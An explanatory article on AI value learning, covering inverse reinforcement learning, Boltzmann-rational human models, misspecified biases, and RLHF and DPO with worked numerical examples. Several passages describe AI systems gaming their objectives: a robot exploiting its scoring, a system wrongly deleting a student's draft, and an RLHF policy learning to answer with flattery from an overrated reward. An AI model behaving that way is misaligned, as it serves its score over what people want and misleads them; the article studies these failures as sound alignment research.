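# Learning human values with AI systems, and how far it depends on predicting people

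## What is value learning, and where does prediction enter it?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer from evidence what people want, so that it can act accordingly. The evidence may be how people behave, which of two options they pick, what they tell the system, or an objective a designer has written. The alternative is to write the objective by hand and have the system pursue it as written, which works well enough for chess.

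It works less well in a living room. Suppose a household robot carries drinks from the kitchen to the sofa, with a pale rug in between. Its designer awards a point for each drink delivered and deducts a little for each second spent. The shortest route crosses the rug, so the robot drives over it with muddy wheels, because nothing in the score concerns rugs. The designer adds a penalty for touching the rug. Now the robot leaves a dropped glass there, because it would lose points by fetching it. Each repair covers a case the designer has thought of, but people care about many things they would never think to list. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a general difficulty in conveying the behaviour one wants to a machine outside the simplest settings. Small errors can also do large damage, according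 to the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, which therefore considers learning the objective from data. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates, and it could perhaps find an objective in the same way.

The household gives the robot plenty of data. People walk round the rug, and they shout when the robot heads for it. The robot can also learn from the state of the room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that a pristine carpet beside a well-used path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet, though the robot never saw them do it.

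### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe a task like the robot's as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the robot is, how dirty the rug is), actions (roll forward, turn, stop), a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function gives states, actions or outcomes a numerical score. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run.

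Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. In value learning, the reward function usually represents a person's values, and the system has to infer it because nobody observes it directly. In a post on the pitfalls of inferring preferences from actions, Steinhardt and Evans identify this as the root of the difficulty, since a system can check its predictions of what people do against what they did, but has no such check for what they value.

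To infer values from evidence, the system therefore needs a human model, which is an assumed link from a person's values and beliefs to what that person does, says or chooses. Without this model, the system can't tell whether footsteps round the rug count for or against a particular reward function.

The link can be wrong. Suppose the residents walk round the rug because the dog sleeps on it, but the robot's model of humans includes only dirt, rugs and arriving on time, not dogs. The robot will infer that the residents dislike treading on the rug, and will become more confident of this each time they walk round it. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot represent the true process.

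### Three jobs for prediction

The human model predicts people's behaviour from their values, and value learning uses it in reverse to infer their values from their behaviour. How well the model predicts behaviour is separate from whether it has the right values. In the dog example, the robot predicts very accurately that people will keep off the rug, but it is wrong about what they value.

Acting on values requires a different kind of prediction, about what actions will do. A system makes these predictions with a world model, which represents how its surroundings change and respond to actions. In an MDP, this is the transition function. The robot can use its world model to predict that muddy wheels will leave marks, but the reward function determines whether marks are bad. In textbook problems, the designer supplies the world model. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of learning from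 an expert parking a car, where a car simulator can serve as the world model. They contrast this with learning from YouTube videos and history books, where no one has the transition function and the system would have to learn it too.

The distinction between the two models is less clear in practice, because people are part of the world. A world model good enough to run a household has to include the residents and predict, for example, that someone will shout when the robot rolls onto the rug. It can do that without any component that separates what the residents want from what they do by habit or mistake.

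Prediction also serves as a training objective, the number that training pushes up or down. Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts observed data. Two common measures are the share of forecasts that were correct and log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over the data, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave 90% to the true outcome has a loss of 0.11, one that gave 60% has a loss of 0.51, and one that gave 1% has a loss of 4.6. If each model's forecast is the outcome it gave the higher probability, the 90% and 60% models have the same share correct but different log losses.

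Engineers can train a human model or a world model on log loss, as they do language models. Plain log loss gives every forecast equal weight, whatever it is about, so predicting whether a resident will scratch her ear counts as much as predicting whether she will call an ambulance.

### Feedback as a choice

Demonstrations, comparisons and written objectives look like very different things to learn from. Jeon and colleagues showed that one form covers them all, which they call reward-rational choice. Any piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. A "grounding function" translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores trajectories and cannot score a sentence or a press of a button directly. And the person chooses with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward:

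> P(person chooses c) = exp(β × expected reward of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × expected reward of c′) over every option c′ in the set

This model is called Boltzmann rationality. Its parameter β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best option.

The resident has two options, going round the rug and going across it. If she wants to protect the rug, going round might have a reward of 2 and going across a reward of 1. With β = 1, the chance that she goes round is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 73%. If she only wants to save time, the two rewards are swapped, and the chance that she goes round is 27%.

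The robot can also use this model in reverse, to infer what she values from what she does. It starts with even odds between "protects the rug" and "saves time" and sees her walk around the rug. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what it saw and rescales, which puts "protects the rug" at 73%. A second detour raises that to 88%. If the designer had set β to 3, a single detour would have raised it to 95%, and with β at 0, no number of detours would have changed it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on β, an assumption about the person that the designer made before the robot observed her.

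The three main kinds of feedback differ only in the options and in what each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options the person chose among | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The trajectories the robot would follow under it in the training environment |

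Inverse reinforcement learning learns from demonstrations, preference learning from comparisons, and inverse reward design from reward functions that a designer has written. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as an order. The reward can be trusted in situations where the designer tried it out, but it may fail in others.

Different types of feedback also carry different amounts of information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal. If a person is shown one route across the rug and one around it, and prefers the one around it, that comparison rules out reward functions that make stepping on the rug good. It doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good or bad, because both routes end there. If the person instead demonstrates the same detour, they are choosing it over every other possible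 trajectory, including those that never reach the goal, so the demonstration also rules out reward functions that make reaching the goal bad.

The form is useful for feedback that does not look like a choice. When someone switches the robot off in front of the rug, the other option is to do nothing. Switching off stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take, so the robot learns that the resident prefers the former. The designer guessed this set of options, and Jeon and colleagues name a wrong guess as a major concern for reward learning, along with a wrong grounding or a wrong β. The sleeping dog example shows such a wrong guess, because "across" was not really available with the dog in the way.

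### How good is the Boltzmann assumption?

There are principled arguments for the exponential form. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the idea that people settle for good enough. If we assume only that a person falls short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution follows, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a consistency requirement under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. Given three options, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, while the corresponding value differences add. The rule that turns value differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and only an exponential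 does that while giving better options higher probabilities.

This result holds only when there are at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the requirement, so the exponential form is a convention in pairwise comparisons. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, and they do not establish that people choose this way.

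In some respects, people plainly do not choose as the Boltzmann rule predicts. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, even though rewording a reply does not make its content more attractive. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe a different problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that tunes language models on human judgements. Designers typically fix β at one value for all annotators and comparisons, which treats every departure from a person's real preference as random noise. More data averages out random noise, but it does not remove a cognitive bias that pushes many people in the same direction. Their remedy keeps the formula but lowers β for comparisons that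 another language model flags as probably biased. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann rule describes someone who fails to optimise a reward, not someone who is still finding out what she likes.

Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so choice data can determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, as Pitis notes. The resident who goes round the rug 73% of the time may have a mild preference that she follows fairly reliably or a strong one that she follows carelessly, and her choices alone can't show which.

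### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much of this a designer needs to get right depends on the aim. Narrow value learning tries to learn what people want in one domain. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the examples of a system that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without introducing new ones. Ambitious value learning tries to learn everything people value, well enough that a system optimising for it would serve them better than they could serve themselves. As the article describes it, such a system could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person had died.

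The ambitious version has to answer questions that people have no ready answers to, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against that of others, which creatures count, and what to do with technologies nobody has foreseen. Its model of humans must work in situations that no data cover. The Arbital article says it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and observe what they do. Even so, it claims only that success would define what the system should do. Getting a real system to do it would still be an unsolved problem.

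Narrow learning looks far more tractable, and nearly all existing methods are designed for it. The objection is that machines will eventually plan much better than people, and learning people's everyday subgoals may then no longer be enough. The Arbital article replies that some of those subgoals are broad, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they use and better understanding what they themselves want. A system that learned these aims robustly could use its full abilities to pursue them and keep asking for guidance as circumstances changed. The article acknowledges that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems is poorly understood.

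Either way, the system learns about values through prediction, which leads to the underinvestment argument. According to this argument, a system built for predictive accuracy will devote less data, capacity or training pressure to the distinctions that identify values than it needs to act on those values well. This is because, as Steinhardt and Evans observe, a large change in the model of a person may make only a small difference to accuracy. One reply is that good predictors learn values anyway. *Alignment By Default* argues that a strong predictor with limited capacity needs compact summaries of the world, and that human values are probably among them. The other reply is to predict first and apply values afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports two image-classification tasks in which training on an ordinary loss, then weighting errors by how much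 they matter to people only at the end, gave better results than building those weights into training. The results were judged by the same weights.

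## How are values inferred from behaviour, and what if the model of the person is wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a record of what someone did. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for a person who behaves optimally. They described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they therefore needed a further criterion, and looked for a reward function that also clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones.

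The Bayesian form of IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007, does not pick a single winner. It spreads probability over all the candidates:

> P(R given the actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ given s₁, R) × P(a₂ given s₂, R) × …

This is Bayes' rule again, with one factor for each action a that the person took in a state s. The human model supplies these factors, which are called likelihoods. Multiplying them by the prior, P(R), and rescaling the product gives the posterior.

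The likelihoods usually come from the Boltzmann rule. In the rug example the resident chose between whole routes, but in an MDP people act one step at a time, and a step may be worth taking only for what it leads to. The rule therefore scores each action by its Q-value, the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. To find the Q-values, the system has to solve the planning problem afresh for every candidate reward function. That is hard outside simple cases, and Steinhardt and Evans note that most work on IRL approximates the solution.

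A woman at home at six in the evening can walk to a café or stay in. The system considers two reward functions. Under the first, a coffee at the café is worth 3 to her and the walk is worth −1. Under the second, she has no interest in the coffee and the walk is worth 1. Staying in is worth 0 under both, and β is 1. The designer gives the first reward function a prior probability of 60%, and the system then sees her set out for the café.

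| | Wants coffee | Wants a walk |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 40% |
| Q-value of setting out | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Probability that she sets out | 88% | 73% |
| Prior × probability | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Posterior | 64% | 36% |

The evidence is weak, since both reward functions make the walk likely.

### Errors about what the person knew or could have done

Now suppose that the café closed at half past five and she didn't know. The table is still right, because it is based on what she believed about the trip. But the simplest versions of IRL assume that the person has full knowledge of the world. On that assumption, a woman who wanted coffee would get only the walk, which she values at −1, so the probability of her going drops from 88% to 27%. With the same prior and the same observed walk, the probability that she wanted coffee is now 36%, and the system infers that she probably likes walking.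 This example comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who give others like it. Someone who takes a pill that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong box, or may want the side effects. If a model doesn't allow for forgetting, it will infer that a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password intends to keep resetting it.

Mistakes about what a person can do have similar effects. If the human model includes an action she can't take, her never taking it looks like a strong wish to avoid it. When the data are videos, the system must first identify which movements count as actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values depends on what was happening in his mind. If an off-the-shelf classifier labels it an action, the system treats the blow as evidence of his values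 without anyone having considered whether it is.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines one kind of error, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts with the flashy wrapper, and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheap packet, which holds more peanuts, infers that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

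They then ran simulations in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than it would have done had it assumed the right set, so a negative figure means that the error happened to help.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Robot's assumed set, compared with hers | Mean regret |
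|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors made no difference to the robot's performance. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These happen when the best demonstration the person can give is the worst of those the robot assumes she could have given. In one case, she had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

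Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes this reversal less likely. But assuming too many options can also cause mistakes, as it did with the peanut robot. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their sets of options at random, so their results give little idea of which errors real people would cause. In their one test with a realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and regret was 0.666.

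### Alice's nine days

A person may know all the facts and options and still choose in a way the human model can't represent. Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of -1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The system knows the utilities of working and waiting and has to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

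A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. A system that assumes she is perfectly rational therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is less than 1, meaning that finishing isn't worth the trouble. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a human model in which Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise, and the system had to infer the noise level too. After six days, when there was still time to help her, the system was very confident, and wrong, that she did not care about the task. When she finished it, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had begun, so the system had learnt almost nothing from nine days of observation. This happened because the model could explain eight days of waiting followed by work only as noise, and a very noisy person's choices reveal little about what she wants.

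Their other human model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a standard account of procrastination and temptation. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward, or the effort of a task, that is d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures her impatience. To illustrate how this produces Alice's behaviour, suppose R is 2.4, k is 1 and the reward arrives the day after she works. If she works today, the effort counts as 1 and the reward as 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. If she works tomorrow, the effort counts as 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the reward as 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8, a net gain of 0.3. So she plans to work tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, and she puts the task off again. On the ninth day she can no longer delay, so she does the task because a net gain of 0.2 is better than nothing.

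This Alice values the finished paper at more than twice the trouble of writing it. The model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. Evans, in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, reports the same pattern for temptation and for decisions about when to try something new. In both cases, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily wrong about a biased person's preferences, while a version that includes the bias can recover them.

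Checking predictions would not have exposed the error early enough, because "Alice does not care" is correct on eight days out of nine. Steinhardt and Evans give a more extreme example, with 99 dull days before the goal. The model of the person also has to include the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because it takes more work than expected. A system that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

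To observe a long plan, a system also has to follow one person for months, but most available data are short snapshots of many people. Services that follow individuals capture only their online activity. They may record a student reading course notes nearly every day but miss the exam and the internship that the reading was for.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Unlike Alice, whose habits stay the same, other people change while the system watches, because they are still finding out how a task works or what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* raised this as an objection to the Boltzmann rule. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) measured the effect of ignoring this learning in simulation. Their learner moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two rewarded squares. She started with no idea of what anything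 was worth and updated her estimates after each attempt. There were 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, a system that treated her policy as fixed still gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%.

Inference was worst on the learner's earliest attempts and improved as her behaviour became steadier, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. A system that modelled her as learning could tolerate errors in the details of how she learned. With one learner, the true reward function got at least 20% over most of the range of learning rules the system might assume.

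### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly right one yields nearly right values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for the many IRL methods that report only the reward function under which the observed actions are most probable, without computing a posterior. They measured error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is the extra log loss from forecasting her actions with the model instead of the true probabilities. Their results therefore bear on how far accurate prediction guarantees accurately inferred values.

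The first result is that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters, the numbers that fix the reward function. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that tolerance of the human model in every state, yet whose parameters the system gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows.

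One example from Hong and colleagues amounts to a person choosing settings on a slider from 0 to 1. She prefers either low settings or high ones, and the system observes a single choice, at 1, and infers that she prefers high settings. She actually prefers low ones but greatly overrates a narrow range of settings next to 1. This range can be so narrow that she rarely chooses from it, so a human model that omits the bias still predicts her choices almost perfectly. The system gets her preference wrong because the one choice it observed falls in that range. Hong and colleagues point out that the example requires a contrived person, whose bias affects exactly the actions in the data and not the ones near them.

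Their second result rules such people out by assumption and gets a guarantee in return:

> expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average extra log loss

Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. So once raising the parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they found that the assumption fails for a nearly optimal walker on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data would single out one reward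 function if the human model were right, which is often false.

The constant c matters as much as the log loss. It is small when a change in the reward hardly changes what the person does. An extra log loss of 0.1 limits the expected squared error to 0.05 when c is 4, but only to 5 when c is 0.04. A human model can therefore satisfy the bound and predict very well, yet still be badly wrong about any value that seldom shows in behaviour.

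For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the extra log loss by the size of the bias, but these bounds are loose. If a person misjudges how the world responds to her actions, the bound multiplies her error by 2 × the number of actions × the largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ at 0.98, close to the settings of their grid experiments, the multiplier is 75,000. The theory shows that the error in the inferred reward vanishes as the human model approaches the truth, but not that any human model now in use is close enough.

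The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over a slippery floor. In a lunar-landing game, the simulated players misjudged their thrusters or were still learning. In all these simulations, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing the game. Most did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This was an easy test, though, because the "real" policy was a network trained to imitate the ten players pooled together, and the system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

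Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, got much worse results from the usual default. They built simulated people by tampering with the Bellman update, the rule that computes how much a state is worth:

> value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the expected (reward now + γ × value of the next state)

Replacing "the highest" with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann-rational person. Distorting the probabilities behind "expected" gives an optimist, or someone who believes she can control chance. Distorting the rewards gives someone who hates losses more than she likes gains, and lowering γ gives someone short-sighted. In 20 small random MDPs, the system had to infer which of 64 reward functions such a person had. When it treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

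The two sets of findings are compatible. In Hong's experiments, the error shrinks as the model of the person becomes more accurate, but the Boltzmann rule can differ greatly from how a short-sighted person behaves. Chan's system was also Bayesian, so it multiplied the wrong likelihoods together and could become more confident with every action it observed.

Modelling the right kind of bias often helped a great deal. A system that modelled the person as short-sighted usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it had the wrong degree or the wrong form of short-sightedness. By that standard, Horter and colleagues' remedy of lowering β for suspect comparisons is only partial, because it doesn't represent the direction of the bias.

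### When irrational people are easier to read

Chan and colleagues found that a system with the right model of a person can learn more from her when she is biased than when she is perfectly rational, although they had expected the rational person to be the best one to learn from. With enough data, seven of their eight kinds of bias had some setting at which this happened.

This is because a rational person may behave identically under quite different reward functions. One of their grids has a large reward beyond a hole and a smaller reward nearby. The rational walker always makes the detour to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted walker heads for the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from her route whether it has any value.

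They found the same in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the system had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. If the system knew nothing, its log loss would be 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. With a driver who planned seven steps ahead, its log loss was 1.383, so it learnt almost nothing. With a driver who planned three steps ahead, it was 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50%. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had, while the one who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

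Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows which is better but not by how much, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the worse option more often when the difference is small. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases the reward can be fully inferred from a Boltzmann-rational person's policy but not at all from a rational person's. But the system has to know β already, because larger rewards with a lower β produce the same mistakes.

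Learners can reveal their preferences in a similar way. Giles and Chan describe a person with two buttons, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the buttons are so unreliable that each is equally likely to produce either fruit, the choices of someone who knows this don't reveal which fruit she prefers. But a learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again has shown that she likes apples. In their grid, the learner revealed more than a demonstrator who was no longer learning if choices were noisy, and less if they were nearly optimal.

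All of this depends on a precise model of the person's errors. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly. For people without this training, someone has to supply the model.

### Learning the human model from data

Instead of guessing people's biases, a system can try to learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. It can also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the output matches, which is how the system infers what an unfamiliar demonstrator wants. The method still needs some assumption, because otherwise any apparent preference could be explained as a bias. They tried two versions. In one, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations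 and learnt the biases from those. In the other, it was given none, but the network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are not too far from optimal.

They tested both on 14-by-14 grids with twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal one and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The first two columns below show the share of the possible reward that an optimal planner collected using the inferred reward function. The last column shows the share of the optimal demonstrator's actions that each method predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

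| Human model | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learnt from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learnt from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learnt from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
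| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues still concluded that approximate planning lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained, because an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator and their networks only about 87%. But on average across all twelve demonstrators, both versions that learnt biases did better than the exact planner. It did well when its assumption held but sometimes did very badly when it didn't, recovering only 8.7% from an optimal demonstrator with Boltzmann noise added. The demonstrators were simulated people with tidy biases that stayed the same from task to task, but real biases may vary.

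The random start predicted actions better than every other method for all twelve demonstrators, but its reward function was almost worthless. Training only required the network and the reward function to produce the right actions together, and nothing tied the "reward" numbers to what the demonstrator wanted. A planner that avoids high numbers can produce the right actions perfectly well if the reward function is inverted. The exact planner had the best reward function for the optimal demonstrator but the worst predictions. Part of its low accuracy may be an artefact, since several moves are often equally good and a method gets no credit for predicting a different one from the demonstrator's. Even so, a designer who chose among these methods by their accuracy on new maps would have picked the random start, which had learnt almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

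## What does a system learn from comparisons between options?

Preference learning uses people's comparisons between options. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues learnt rewards from people's choices between two trajectories, and developers later applied the idea to language models' answers.

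A language model first learns to predict text, including text that people wouldn't want it to write. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model has to account for the misconception to predict text well, but nobody wants a chatbot to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The system learns from comparisons which of its possible responses people prefer.

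### From choices to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

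> P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1, so the odds of choosing A over B are exp(score of A − score of B). Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a rug, and 75% of annotators prefer an answer recommending blotting to one recommending scrubbing. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, about 1.1. If 90% prefer blotting, the gap is ln 9, about 2.2, and if 99% do, it is ln 99, about 4.6.

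Training finds these gaps by minimising log loss. In the rug example, the average loss per comparison is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.56 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.65 at a gap of 2.2, so training moves the scores towards a gap of 1.1, which matches the annotators' split.

If the formula is right, unlimited comparisons of every pair of options determine the difference between any two scores. The only thing left unknown is a constant that could be added to all the scores, which doesn't affect which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a known result for cases where the people making the comparisons see everything that happened.

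In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model, now the policy, to write answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number λ (lambda) times the KL divergence between the two models, and the policy that best balances score against penalty has a simple form:

> new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score ÷ λ)

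If the starting model recommends blotting and scrubbing equally often, the new policy recommends blotting three times as often when λ is 1. When λ is 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost always recommends blotting even though a quarter of the annotators did not prefer it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty matters because it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps the policy's answers varied.

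### Leaving out the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the last formula backwards. Since it gives the best policy for any set of scores, it also gives the scores for which any particular policy would be best:

> score of an answer = λ × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Calculating the constant takes a lot of computation because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on the annotators' choices, again with log loss.

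Suppose λ is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of the blotting answer and halved that of the scrubbing answer. The implied gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which predicts that only 53% of annotators prefer blotting. To predict 75%, the model has to shift the ratio to 59,049 to 1, the same ratio that the reinforcement learning version reaches.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the usual pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising text and producing dialogue. It is also simpler, because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. But like the usual pipeline, DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so any error in that model of human choice also affects DPO.

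### Does a more accurate reward model give better behaviour?

Developers train a reward model to predict choices between answers, and usually compare trained models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. But the policy trained with the reward model depends most on the answers with the highest scores, which may be rare in the data.

Suppose a chatbot answers one prompt in a thousand with nothing but compliments. The reward model correctly gives all the other answers equal scores, but it wrongly scores the compliments 10 points higher. Compliments appear in only about 0.2% of comparisons, so the reward model is right in about 99.8% of them, and the mistake adds only about 0.02 to its average log loss. But with λ at 1, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the trained policy answers with compliments 96% of the time.

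This can happen at any average accuracy short of perfection. If the compliments were a thousand times rarer, a score 7 points higher would have the same effect on the policy, and the mistake would add only 0.00003 to the log loss. A low average error therefore doesn't limit regret. If every score were within 0.1 of the truth, however, the policy with the highest expected score could lose at most 0.2 in true reward. A larger λ also helps, but it makes the policy recommend blotting less often. With λ at 2, the policy offers compliments only 13% of the time and recommends blotting 63% of the time.

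The mechanism behind this extreme example is general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as a distribution shift. The reward model learns from one distribution of answers, but training then changes which answers the policy gives, and good predictions on the old answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates. According to the review, this can produce repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge to be poor. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that theoretical guarantees about average prediction error don't match the purpose of a reward model, because the policy depends on the exponential of the reward model's scores.

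One remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it every so often on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, though it can't help with answers that nobody compared.

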